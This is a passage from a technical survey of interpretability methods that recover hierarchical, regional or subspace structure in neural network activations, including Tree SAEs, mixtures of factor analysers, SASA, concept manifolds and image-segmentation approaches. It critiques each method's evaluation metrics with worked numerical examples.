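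Cao and colleagues report that Tree SAEs have many more dead latents than other SAEs, which they attribute to the rigid structure. One of their experiments seems to conflict with this. Reassignment reduced the share of dead latents in a four-layer Tree SAE to almost zero in every layer, compared with 8% in the third layer without it. The difference may arise because that experiment applied an extra loss against dead latents to every layer, while the main experiments applied it only to the first. Limiting the loss to the first layer improved reconstruction but left more latents dead.

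### Why firing together is not enough

The gate guarantees that a parent is active whenever its child is. Researchers often use the same property to find parents and children in ordinary SAEs. Cao and colleagues call it activation coverage:

coverage = (number of inputs where both latents fire) / (number of inputs where the child fires)

If coverage exceeds a chosen threshold, the pair counts as parent and child. They argue that this condition is necessary but not sufficient, and give two kinds of counterexample.

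The first involves latents that fire very often. One latent in a Tree SAE fires on 20% of tokens and has no identified meaning. Its direction is close to the main direction of variation in GPT-2 small's activations. Many specific latents have perfect coverage under it. By chance, it would fire on only about 20% of the tokens where an unrelated child fires, so perfect coverage indicates some dependence. But the two latents can depend on the same broad property of the activations without one being a special case of the other.

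In the second kind, the parent does have a clear meaning. A latent for time fires mostly on words like "today", "morning" and the names of weekdays. By the coverage measure it has three children, all with perfect scores. Two fire on more specific time words, but the third fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent fires only weakly on those words, but coverage counts any strength above zero as active, so this weak response counts as much as the strong response to "morning".

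To exclude such pairs, Cao and colleagues add what they call the reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to detect the tokens on which the child fires, and treat the probe's direction d* as the direction of the child concept. The score for a pair is

min(d*·w_c, d*·w_p)

where w_c and w_p are the decoder directions of the child and the parent. Taking the smaller value means that both must align with the concept. If the child concept has direction (p + c)/√2, then p and c each score about 0.71, and the pair passes. A parent at right angles to both scores zero. The time latent aligned well with the probes for its two time-related children but much less with the probe for the political one.

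This condition doesn't work alone either. Cao and colleagues looked for the parent of a latent for "Monday" and found that a latent for number prefixes, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly", aligned better with the probe than the time latent did. Coverage excludes the prefix latent. A true pair can also fail the test, depending on what the probe learns. If c occurs only together with p, a probe can detect the child from c alone, and its direction might then leave out p.

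The paper's comparison of Tree SAEs with other SAEs trained on GPT-2 small used 100 parents sampled from the more active half of each dictionary. A proposed parent-child pair passed if both of its directions were among the five that best matched the child's probe. Far more pairs passed in Tree SAEs than in TopK, Matryoshka or matching pursuit SAEs. Links stored in the tree passed slightly more often than links found afterwards in the same dictionary.

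Cao and colleagues designed the cumulative loss to satisfy this condition, so the result is stronger evidence that the training works than that GPT-2 contains such a tree. Some stored links still fail the test. Tree SAEs performed about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, slightly worse on composition, and better on reconstruction. Siblings fired together less than 3% of the time, as expected for different kinds of the same thing. But the sparsest two-layer version allowed only six of its 18,432 second-layer latents to fire at once, so any two would rarely overlap anyway.

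### Recovering links from a finished dictionary

A researcher who already has a dictionary can look for links between parent and child latents without retraining it. Bricken and colleagues introduced a common measure for this, masked cosine similarity. It is the cosine between two latents' strengths across many tokens, using only the tokens where a chosen one of the two is active. The original version computes this once with each latent as the chosen one and takes the larger value. To find parents, Bussmann and colleagues use only the tokens where the child is active, multiply the cosine by the ratio of the child's maximum strength to the parent's, and draw a link if the result is above 0.6.

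The cosine ignores how strongly the parent fires overall. Suppose a child fires at 10 on three tokens and its supposed parent fires at 0.1 on each. The cosine is 1, the same as if the parent had fired at 10. The extra scaling doesn't correct this if the parent reaches 10 on other tokens, as a time latent would on "morning". So the measure can produce the same false link between time and politics as coverage does.

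Cao and colleagues tried four versions on their Tree SAEs. The best version replaced each strength with 1 or 0 and left out the scaling, while the worst kept both the strengths and the scaling. With ones and zeros, the cosine over the child's tokens equals the square root of activation coverage, so the two measures rank candidate parents in the same order.

Both measures also miss real links when absorption occurs. The latent for "short" fires exactly where the latent for "starts with S" fails to, so their coverage on that token is zero. Recovering the hierarchy after training therefore works worst in the dictionaries where repairing it would be most useful.

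Coverage is a conditional firing probability, and these probabilities can also produce a whole graph. Grandien and colleagues use a method by Wittenmayer and colleagues that links a general latent to a specific one if the general one is active often enough when the specific one is. They remove very small groups and latents with too many links, and then drop redundant links, such as a direct link from "animal" to "poodle" when "animal" already leads to "dog" and "dog" to "poodle". Unlike the feature forest and Tree SAE, this graph allows a latent to have several parents, so a latent for Einstein could have both scientists and Germans as parents.

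For a TopK SAE on CLIP image embeddings, this method produced a graph of about 2,100 latents, roughly a third of the dictionary. It produced no graph for a matching pursuit SAE, because that SAE's encoder rarely activates similar latents together. Grandien and colleagues did get a graph for the matching pursuit SAE when they switched to masked cosine similarity, but the supposed children were rarely more specific than their parents. Whether a dictionary appears to have a hierarchy can therefore depend on the encoder and the rule for drawing links, as well as on the network.

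Some graphs also link latents that have nothing in common except that they fire together. Other links reflect something real about the network, but the child is not a kind of the parent. In one graph, a "pool" latent has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards tables. CLIP learned from captions, which use the word "pool" for both swimming pools and billiards, so its embeddings place very different images close together.

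*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) suggests that such links may be the rule in language models. It examined 916 links in which one latent's firing contained another's, and counted a link as taxonomic only if the two latents shared at least half of their eight top tokens. 99.6% of the links failed this test, and the average overlap was under 6%. The paper concludes that one latent usually predicts the context in which another fires. But the test is strict, because the eight strongest tokens for an "animal" latent might not include any of the eight strongest for a "poodle" latent, even though poodles are animals. The result shows that containment alone doesn't establish a taxonomy, but it probably overstates how rare taxonomic links are.

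### Families and groups made by hand

Researchers can also look for clusters of latents that fire together, rather than testing one pair at a time. Luo and colleagues cite 2024 work by Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom that found hubs, where an abstract latent co-occurs with many specialised ones. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Neill, Wu and colleagues built a method on the same pattern. They trained SAEs on text embeddings of about 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine learning abstracts, with each abstract represented as one vector.

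They began with latents that a language model could describe accurately. To measure how strongly each pair was linked, they divided the number of abstracts where both fired by the number where one of them fired. They dropped links below 0.1 and built a maximum spanning tree from the rest, which connects the latents by their strongest links without forming any loops. They pointed each link from the more common latent to the rarer one and identified a "feature family" below each starting point. They then removed the parents and repeated the process to find smaller families.

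The method assumes that more common latents are more general. In astrophysics, "galaxy" might well be more common than "telescope", and the two would often appear in the same abstract. The method could then put "telescope" under "galaxy", although a telescope is neither a kind of galaxy nor a part of one. A spanning tree also has no loops by construction, so getting a tree from this procedure doesn't show that the latents already had a tree-like structure.

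Firing patterns are a better check, since siblings that are different kinds of the same thing should rarely fire together. In the smallest astrophysics SAE, parents and children fired together about 11 times as often as siblings did. In the largest machine learning SAE, the ratio was only 1.2, so many of its families look more like sets of topics that appear in the same papers. Depending on the SAE, 23% to 41% of latents belonged to a family that a language model could describe well enough to predict where the family fired.

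O'Neill and colleagues also used the families to change search results. They adjusted all of a family's latents in a query's embedding, then asked a language model to identify from the new results which topic had changed. Turning a family down worked better than rewriting the query in words, but turning one up did not. They suggest this is because removing a topic requires removing all its subtopics, while adding a general topic doesn't require adding each specific one. This is some evidence that the families are useful, even where the links inside them don't mean that one feature is a kind of another.

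In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic use attribution graphs, which trace how features influence each other and the model's output on a single prompt. A graph can contain many features with similar roles, so the researchers group these by hand into "supernodes". In one example, the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. One supernode contains features related to Texas, and another contains features that promote the name of a capital.

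A supernode is a set of features with no parent feature. Its members need not be subtypes of one concept, as long as they play a similar role on the prompt being studied. The person making the graph decides what counts as similar, so two people could group the same features differently, or merge features that have different functions. Researchers can partly check a grouping by intervening on it. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This shows that the group as a whole represents the state, but not that each feature belongs in the group.

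## Dividing activation space into regions instead of directions

All the dictionaries above describe an activation as a sum of directions. Activations from similar contexts tend to be close together, so a method can instead segment activation space into regions and describe each activation by the region it lies in.

### One formula for directions and regions

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that both approaches solve the same problem under different constraints. Suppose the rows of a matrix A are activations. Each method looks for two matrices U and V such that

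A ≈ UVᵀ

The columns of V are the dictionary, and each row of U lists how much of each dictionary entry one activation uses. All the methods try to make the squared error small, but they restrict U and V differently:

- K-means clustering allows a single 1 in each row of U and zeros elsewhere. The columns of V are then the centres of clusters.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the columns of V to be at right angles and to have length one.
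- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in U or V.
- An SAE computes U with an encoder and allows only a few non-zero entries per row, out of a large dictionary.

The "blue circle" activation from earlier, (3, 4.1), shows the difference. Suppose the four methods have learned the dictionaries in this table, and the SAE is allowed only one latent.

| Method | Dictionary | Row of U | Squared error |
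| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K-means | (4, 0), (0, 4), (2.7, 3.6) | 0, 0, 1 | 0.34 |
| PCA | (0.6, 0.8), (−0.8, 0.6) | 5.08, 0.06 | 0 |
| NMF | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 3, 4.1 | 0 |
| SAE | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) | 0, 0, 5.08 | 0.004 |

K-means returns the centre of the blue circles, (2.7, 3.6), and cannot scale it up to match a stronger activation. It also cannot combine the centre for other blue things with the centre for other circles to represent a blue circle, so it needs a third centre for blue circles.

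Fel and colleagues compared PCA, K-means and NMF on the last layer of three image classifiers, using 16,000 images from each of ten ImageNet classes. The experiment predates the large SAEs described above, and its measurements do not include an SAE. These are the results for one classifier, ResNet50:

| | PCA | K-means | NMF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative reconstruction error | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
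| Share of zeros in U | 0% | 95% | 44% |
| Change in the dictionary between data samples | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Distance from reconstructions to real activations | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

K-means had the most stable dictionary but the worst reconstructions, and PCA had the reverse. Fel and colleagues favoured NMF as a compromise, but it can only produce non-negative reconstructions. It therefore suits activations after a ReLU but not a transformer's residual stream, which has negative entries.

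*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025), a later version of the framework, adds archetypal analysis, which requires each dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activations. Rocchi and colleagues also stress that many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations equally well. A low reconstruction error is therefore not enough to determine whether regions or directions better describe a network's activations.

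### Regions with their own directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, keep the clusters of K-means but give each cluster a few directions of its own. They use a Mixture of Factor Analyzers (MFA), a statistical model that Ghahramani and Hinton described in 1996. It assumes that an activation x from region k has the form

x = μₖ + Wₖzₖ + noise

where μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ are its local directions, called loadings, and zₖ holds the activation's coordinates along them. The noise has a separate variance for each dimension, and all regions share these variances. Training starts from K-means centres and then adjusts everything to make the training activations as probable as possible.

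A trained MFA breaks down an activation in three steps:

1. It calculates the probability Rₖ(x) that x belongs to each region, from how common the region is and how well its centre and loadings fit x.
2. For each region, it subtracts the centre from x and estimates the local coordinates ẑₖ that best explain the remainder.
3. It adds each region's centre and local offset, and averages the results using the probabilities as weights:

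x̂ = Σ Rₖ(x)(μₖ + Wₖẑₖ)

For example, suppose there are two equally common regions and the noise has variance 1 in both dimensions. Region A has its centre at (0, 0) and one loading, (3, 0). Region B has its centre at (6, 0) and one loading, (0, 3). The activation (4, 0) is closer to the centre of B, so K-means would assign it to B. But the horizontal variance is 10 in A and only 1 in B, so the activation is about 1.3 standard deviations from the centre of A and 2 from the centre of B. MFA therefore gives A a probability of 77%.

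Region A reconstructs the activation as (3.6, 0), slightly short of (4, 0) because the model treats the rest as noise. Region B returns its own centre, (6, 0), because its loading is perpendicular to the offset between that centre and the activation. The weighted average of the two is about (4.2, 0). On real activations, MFA mostly relies on a single region, so the reconstruction is in effect one centre plus one local offset.

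MFA also fits the shared formula. With 8,000 regions, each with a centre and ten loadings, the dictionary has 88,000 columns, but a region's loadings contribute to an activation only to the extent that the activation belongs to that region. The individual loadings have no fixed meaning, because rotating a region's loadings among themselves gives exactly the same model. The meaningful parts of each region are its centre and the subspace its loadings span.

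Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 million activations per model. In all four layers, the local directions let an MFA with 1,000 regions, which stores about 11,000 vectors, reconstruct activations at least as well as K-means with 32,000 centres.

### What the two levels contain

One region in Llama covers film and fiction genres. Moving an activation towards its centre makes words such as "thriller", "sitcom" and "fantasy" more likely. Adding one of the region's loadings favours "fantasy" and "RPG", adding another favours "sitcom" and "television", and adding a third favours "detective" and "spy". In this region, the loadings represent subtypes of the concept that the centre represents.

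Another region contains the word "National". Its loadings separate historic registers, sports leagues, and government bodies such as commissions and congresses. These are contexts in which the word appears rather than kinds of "National". The two levels of an MFA are a location in activation space and the variation around it, which may or may not correspond to a category and its subtypes.

GPT-5-mini labelled a sample of regions as narrow (a specific word or pattern) or broad (a theme). In Gemma, narrow regions became more common as the number of regions grew, while in Llama most regions were still broad at 32,000 regions. GPT-5-mini also labelled loadings as semantic or syntactic, and semantic ones were more common in broad regions. The labels for loadings are less certain because human annotators agreed only weakly on them, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1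 is perfect agreement.

Several neighbouring regions can also make up a wider concept, as when separate regions for happiness and surprise sit in a neighbourhood about emotions. Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from the 8,000-region MFAs and had GPT-5-mini judge whether each region's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. At least one neighbour did for 61% of the regions, at least two did for 36%, and all three did for 20%. Overall, about 39% of the neighbours shared the theme. The same test on randomly chosen regions would show how many matches to expect by chance.

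The MFA builds in only regions and their local offsets, so the wider concept has no entry of its own. Researchers have to find it afterwards by searching among nearby centres, much as they search a trained SAE for parent and child features.

### Are regions easier to interpret than SAE latents?

Shafran and colleagues compared their 8,000-region MFAs with public SAEs for the same two models. They broke down 50 activations per method and measured how much of each breakdown people could interpret:

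interpretable share = total length of the interpretable parts / total length of all parts

The average was 0.96 for MFA and 0.29 for the SAEs. This large gap is partly a result of how they did the comparison.

An MFA breakdown has only two parts, a centre and an offset. If the centre has length 9 and the offset has length 3, an interpretable centre is enough for a score of 0.75. An SAE with 60 active latents of equal length would need 45 interpretable latents to reach the same score. The measure also leaves out whatever a method fails to reconstruct. A K-means cluster with a clear theme would score 1, even though it omits everything that distinguishes the activations in the cluster.

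The tests for the two methods also differed. For the SAEs, a language model checked whether an existing description of each latent was relevant to the context. For the local offset in MFA, annotators looked at the activation's nearest neighbours within the region and at the points furthest from it. The offset passed if the activation shared a concept with its neighbours that was weak or absent among the distant points. This test treats the offset's ten coordinates as one part, so a fairer comparison would judge the SAE's active latents as a group in the same way, or require a separate description for each direction in both methods.

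The comparison does support the narrower claim that an MFA gives a short description people can usually understand. Many SAE latents that fire on a given token have descriptions with no obvious connection to it, which makes an SAE's output harder to interpret.

MFA's shorter descriptions often reconstructed activations less accurately. The 8,000-region MFA had a higher error than the SAE in three of the four layers. The paper's table includes exceptions to the claim in its text that the SAEs had the lower error in every setting. In layer 8 of Llama, every MFA had a much lower error than the SAE (0.004 or 0.005, compared with 0.023), and in layer 18 of Gemma, the largest MFA had a slightly lower error. MFA can also fail badly on unusual inputs, because it assigns an activation to some region even if none fits.

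### Changing the model's behaviour

Intervening on the model avoids some of the problems with judging descriptions. Shafran and colleagues used RAVEL, which tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others, and a multiple-choice test of whether it can change which answer position the model selects. For each method, they trained a mask to choose which parts to swap between inputs. The table gives the accuracy at each method's best layer. DAS is a supervised method that searches directly for the subspace that holds the attribute.

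| Model and task | PCA | SAE | MFA | DAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, continent | 70.0% | 71.7% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemma, language | 56.0% | 58.9% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma, country | 53.0% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma, multiple choice | 77.9% | 64.9% | 80.2% | 92.0% |
| Llama, continent | 74.0% | 70.6% | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| Llama, language | 57.0% | 56.8% | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Llama, country | 54.0% | 57.6% | 62.8% | 64.1% |
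| Llama, multiple choice | 74.3% | 65.6% | 70.5% | 91.7% |

MFA beat the SAEs on every task. But Shafran and colleagues trained new, small MFAs on the benchmark's own training examples and reported scores from the best settings, while they took the SAE scores from the benchmark's paper. MFA's lead also depends on the layer. On the country task in Gemma, the SAE did better in layers 6 to 12.

A further experiment helps to show where MFA's advantage comes from. When the mask could use only the regions' centres, Gemma's RAVEL scores barely changed, but its multiple-choice score fell from 80% to 39%. So a region's centre is enough to identify a continent, while the answer position depends on variation within regions.

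In the second, Shafran and colleagues replaced the mixture with a single factor analyser for the whole space, with the same number of loadings as one region. The single analyser matched MFA on RAVEL, so dividing the space into regions doesn't explain the gain there. On multiple choice it reached only about 35% in both models, which they take as evidence that harder tasks need local regions. But it may have failed just because it had too few directions. PCA also uses one set of directions for the whole space, and it scored 78% on Gemma and beat MFA on Llama.

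For steering, Shafran and colleagues move the activation part of the way towards a centre:

x → (1 − α)x + αμₖ

They compared this with adding an SAE direction, using 250 centres or latents per setting. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the generated text matched the concept and how fluent it was. MFA roughly doubled the median combined score on Gemma and raised it by about a third on Llama, except in layer 8. The gain came from matching the concept better, since the text was on average slightly less fluent. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either method, as did ReFT-r1, a supervised steering method.

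Unlike adding a direction, moving towards a centre also removes part of the original activation. When Shafran and colleagues added the centres as directions instead, the average score in one Gemma layer fell from 0.24 to 0.12. The centres therefore seem to work better as locations than as directions.

### When independent properties combine

Regions become inefficient when many properties vary independently. Suppose a text can be in any of ten languages, on any of ten subjects and in any of ten tones. A feature dictionary can describe all 1,000 combinations with 30 directions, but K-means needs 1,000 centres to give each combination its own region.

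Local directions help only partly. An MFA could have one region per subject and describe language and tone through the offset. If none of the languages is a blend of the others, placing ten of them takes nine directions. Placing ten tones takes another nine, for a total of eighteen, but Shafran and colleagues allow only ten loadings. The model would also have to learn the shift towards French separately in each region. Nothing in the model connects these shifts, so someone who wanted to monitor or remove French would have to find it again in every region.

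The assignment probabilities in an MFA don't solve this problem. Because they add up to one, they can represent uncertainty about which region applies, but not that both apply in full. Suppose a region for legal texts has its centre at (4, 0) and a region for French texts has its centre at (0, 4). Giving each a probability of one half produces (2, 2), midway between the centres. But if the network represents French legal text by adding the two centres, its activation is (4, 4).

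Regions work better than directions for properties that don't combine freely. For example, if "National" appears in a limited set of contexts, one region with a few local directions can cover them without a separate entry for each meaning.

### Splitting the dimensions

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) avoids this combinatorial explosion by dividing the dimensions of the space instead of the activations in it. Huang and Hahn assume that a network stores something like variables, which might include the previous token and the topic. Each variable has only one value at a time, so the directions for its values can overlap with little interference, but different variables need orthogonal subspaces. In the example above, three subspaces with ten values each would cover all 1,000 combinations.

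The method looks for subspaces in which activations have close neighbours. Suppose one variable has three values, each with its own direction in the horizontal plane, and another has values along the vertical axis. Each activation is the sum of two vectors, one for each variable's value. Projected onto the horizontal plane, the activations lie along three lines, so most have a near neighbour. A vertical plane mixes the two variables, so activations projected onto it are further from their neighbours.

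The method learns a rotation of the space and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks. It adjusts the rotation to reduce the distance between each activation and its nearest neighbour within each block. It begins with small blocks of equal size and merges two if one still predicts the other too well. In a toy network with 40 features in 12 dimensions, it correctly found two six-dimensional subspaces, one for each group of 20 mutually exclusive features.

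In GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn found separate subspaces for the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. To test the subspaces, they used two tasks where earlier work had traced how the model computes its answer. They swapped the contents of one subspace at a time between prompts and measured how concentrated the effect was. On their scale, 0 means the effect is spread evenly across subspaces, and values near 1 mean that one subspace has nearly all of it. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for subspaces made from clusters of SAE directions and 0.21 for a random rotation. This is good evidence that the subspaces match something the model uses, although the reported scores come from the settings that did best on these same tests. On two of the five tests, the SAE clusters scored higher before adjusting for subspace size.

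They also gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a prompt falsely claiming that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and had the model complete a repetition of the sentence. The model could answer "Literature" from the prompt or "Physics" from memory. Changing a 256-dimensional subspace removed the answers from memory, but using the same subspace to interfere with information from the prompt had no effect. A separate 64-dimensional subspace affected only the use of the prompt.

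The method's subspaces have at least 32 dimensions each, so it can divide GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions into at most 24 subspaces, which limits how many variables it can separate. Huang and Hahn could not interpret some of the smaller subspaces. They suggest finer divisions would help, since a variable such as sentiment may need very few dimensions.

### Dictionaries of subspaces

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) also uses subspaces as the basic parts, but lets them overlap. Its method, SASA, groups the dictionary's directions so that those in the same group switch on or off together. The encoder measures each group's combined strength and keeps the strongest groups. An activation is then a sum of vectors from a few subspaces, so independent properties can still combine. Because the subspaces can overlap, there can be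 far more of them than would fit at right angles to one another.

They designed SASA for features that need several dimensions. The months of the year, for instance, form a ring in the activations of Mistral-7B. If such a ring has radius 1 and an SAE can use only one latent to reconstruct each point, it needs 32 evenly spaced directions to keep every error below about 0.1. With two latents per point, three directions are enough for a perfect reconstruction. Dalili and Mahdavi prove more generally that if fewer latents can fire than the feature has dimensions, the number of directions needed grows without limit as the allowed error shrinks. They also prove that an L1 penalty favours extra directions even when a smaller set would do, for the same reason that it favoured the "blue circle" latent. That second proof doesn't cover TopK.

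An experiment on GPT-2 Small compared SASA with three kinds of SAE, all with 24,576 directions and about 120 active at a time. SASA divided its directions into 4,096 groups of six. For each measure, the table shows SASA's result and the best result from the other three.

| | SASA | Best of the other SAEs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictive performance preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Absorption in ten concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
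| Identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Quality of written explanations | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The absorption figures somewhat favour SASA because the metric scores a whole SASA group as one unit but scores the other SAEs one latent at a time. The test of identifying a family member is fairer because it allows each method at most six directions. It tests, for example, whether a classifier can identify which weekday a text mentions.

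SASA's groups were harder to explain in words, perhaps because each can cover several related things. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons. Its six coordinates place these in separate areas, but the group has no entry for "month" and no explicit relation between months and days.

The groups also affect what the model writes. In Mistral-7B, removing the part of the activation in the month group's subspace lowered the total probability of month names from 86% to 41%. Removing the part in the weekday group's subspace had a similar effect on weekday names, while removing random subspaces had almost no effect.

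### Curved concepts

A ring of months or weekdays is a manifold, a smooth and possibly curved shape with few dimensions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest that an activation might be a sum of points from several manifolds, such as one for the date and one for temperature. In this view, a direction is the special case where the manifold is a straight line.

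They distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. It captures the manifold if the same small group of latents represents every point on it. For a flat ring, this group needs only enough latents to span the ring's plane. The SAE shatters the manifold if different latents represent different stretches of it, such as one latent per weekday. It dilutes the manifold if many overlapping latents represent it and no small group is enough. In an artificial test with 48 known manifolds, SAEs shattered the manifolds when the limit on active latents was low, captured them when it was intermediate, and diluted them when it was high.

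Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE, including TopK and Matryoshka, on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. All five fell into the dilution regime. Reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than it has dimensions, and each latent covered only part of it. When the inputs were calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years ending in a particular digit and others that responded to the decade.

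This suggests another explanation for feature splitting. If a larger dictionary replaces a weekday latent with seven latents, one per day, the seven may cover a single ring in smaller pieces. A tree that lists all seven as children of "weekday" would lose their order and the fact that Sunday is next to Monday. The order seems to matter for the model's output. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the output probabilities changed smoothly.

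MFA has a similar limitation, because each of its regions is flat apart from the noise. It has to cover a curved concept with several neighbouring regions, and their number depends partly on how many regions the researcher chose in total. Counting these regions therefore doesn't show how many subconcepts the model has.

Bhalla and colleagues find manifolds in a finished SAE by looking for latents that fire together more or less often than their individual firing rates and their links to other latents would predict. Latents that capture a manifold fire together more often, while latents that shatter it fire together less often. In a small test on colours, weekdays and temperature, this method grouped the right latents better than comparing their decoder directions did. When applied to a whole dictionary, it also found a manifold they had not looked for, which represents the degree of measurement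 error in scientific text. They still regard the method as a workaround, because many latents respond to parts of several manifolds and blur the groups.

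## Image segments and object parts

Most of the methods above describe one activation at a time. This suits kind-of relations, because "poodle" and "dog" apply to the same patches of an image, so the latents for both can fire on the same activation. But a wheel covers only some of the patches that its car covers, so a method has to compare different places in one image to find parts and wholes. People can draw outlines around parts and objects in images, which also makes the results easy to check.

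### Cutting the image first

ACE, a method from Ghorbani and colleagues (2019), divides photographs of one class, such as cars, into segments of several sizes. It enlarges each segment to the size of a normal input, runs it through the classifier, and clusters the segments by their activations in one layer. If most segments in a cluster show wheels, a person can label the cluster "wheel".

The classifier's activations determine which segments are clustered together, but they don't affect where the segment boundaries are. If the segmentation procedure puts a black tyre and the shadow under it in the same segment, clustering can't separate them.

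Huang, Chen and Rudin (2022), in *SegDiscover*, apply a similar idea to whole scenes, without class labels. Their method has three steps:

1. It divides each image into regions of similar pixels, then merges very small or irregular regions with their largest neighbour of similar hue.
2. It crops each region, fills the surroundings with the dataset's average colour, and runs the crop through an encoder trained without labels. It then clusters the activations.
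3. It gives every pixel the cluster number of its region, and trains a segmentation network to predict these numbers from the whole image.

The last step uses context to correct mistakes, such as a pale piece of wall that the clustering labelled as sky. But it also retrains the encoder, so the final maps partly describe a different network from the one under study. The clusters from the second step are better evidence for explaining the original encoder.

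SegDiscover assigns each pixel to exactly one concept, so a pixel on a wheel can be "wheel" or "car" but not both. Increasing the number of clusters might replace "car" with "wheel", "door" and "windscreen", but the output would not record that these are parts of cars.

### Factorising activations

CRAFT (Fel and colleagues, 2023) uses crops from images of one class, so it doesn't need segments that follow the edges of objects. It applies non-negative matrix factorisation to the crops' activations, which represents each crop as a sum of a few concepts. It then traces each concept's strength back to the pixels that affect it most, producing a heat map. Two concepts can cover the same pixels, unlike in SegDiscover.

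Some of these concepts mix several things. CRAFT can break them up by collecting the crops where a concept is strongest, taking their activations from an earlier layer, and factorising again. This gives sub-concepts that could relate to the parent concept in several ways. A concept for the fronts of cars might divide into headlights and grilles, which are parts, or into the fronts of vans and sports cars, which are kinds. A person has to look at the crops to find out which. As with a Matryoshka SAE, the researcher chooses the number of levels.

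### Comparing units with outlines

Network Dissection (Bau and colleagues, 2017) starts from outlines that people have drawn and labelled. For each unit of an image network, it enlarges the map of the unit's activations to the size of the image and keeps only the pixels where the unit is most active. It then compares these pixels with the outlines of each labelled concept, using a score called intersection over union:

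IoU = (pixels in both areas) / (pixels in at least one area)

Suppose a unit is active on 400 pixels, and the wheels in the images cover 300. If 200 pixels are in both, the IoU for "wheel" is 200 / (400 + 300 − 200) = 0.4. Suppose the cars, including their wheels, cover 2,000 pixels, and 380 of the unit's active pixels fall on them. The IoU for "car" is 380 / (400 + 2,000 − 380), or about 0.19. The method would therefore label the unit "wheel", although half of its active pixels are on wheels and 95% are on cars.

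The score is higher for "wheel" because a small active area can never cover much of a whole car. A perfect wheel detector, active on exactly the 300 wheel pixels, would score only 0.15 for "car". So a low score for the whole doesn't show that a unit is unrelated to it. The share of the unit's pixels inside cars would be a better sign of a part-of relation, but it still wouldn't show which wheel belongs to which car.

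Huang, Chen and Rudin point out that in analyses of this kind, most neurons had no interpretable meaning, and that it is unclear whether the neurons matched to a concept contain all the information about it. These problems led researchers to move from neurons to feature dictionaries.

### Scoring the latents of vision SAEs

A vision transformer divides an image into a grid of square patches and treats each patch as a token. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains SAEs on the activations of single patches, so each latent has a value at every patch. A researcher could therefore score latents against outlines the way Network Dissection scores neurons.

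The size of the patches would limit the scores. For example, a square part 20 pixels wide might be centred on the corner where four 14-pixel-wide patches meet. A latent that fires on exactly those four patches covers 784 pixels, of which 400 belong to the part, so its IoU is only 0.51. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) also reports that some latents have no clear location, and warns that explanations based on their most active patches may fail. Attention moves information between patches, so a latent can fire on one patch because of something in another. A poor match with every outline would therefore not prove that a latent is meaningless.

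Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use labels for whole images instead of outlines. They treat each latent as on or off for an image and use the F1 score to measure how well it matches a label such as "striped belly". Because one concept may be split across several latents, they also score groups of latents, counting a group as on if any of its latents is on. To build a group, they pick the latent that best matches the label, remove the images it covers, and pick another for the remaining images. They stop when the group's score no longer improves.

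This works well if the latents represent different kinds of the same thing, such as one latent per breed for the label "dog". It works less well for Klotz and colleagues' example, which splits "striped belly" into a latent for stripes and a latent for bellies. Suppose 20 of 100 bird photographs show a striped belly. The stripes latent fires on 50 photographs and the belly latent on 80. Both fire on 30, including all 20 that show a striped belly. The table gives the F1 score for each way of using the two latents.

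| Rule | Photographs selected | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stripes | 50 | 0.57 |
| Belly | 80 | 0.40 |
| Stripes or belly | 100 | 0.33 |
| Stripes and belly | 30 | 0.80 |

The procedure would keep only the stripes latent, because adding the belly latent lowers the score. Requiring both latents would work better, but would still select ten wrong photographs, such as birds with plain bellies and striped wings. The latents would correctly indicate what each photograph contains, but not where the stripes are.

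Two of the study's controls would also be useful for scoring latents against outlines. A larger dictionary gets better matches by chance because it has more latents to choose from, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted the score of an SAE with random weights. They also made pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a plain or striped belly, and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off as expected. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to do worse on these pairs, so Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes.

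### Which wheel belongs to which car

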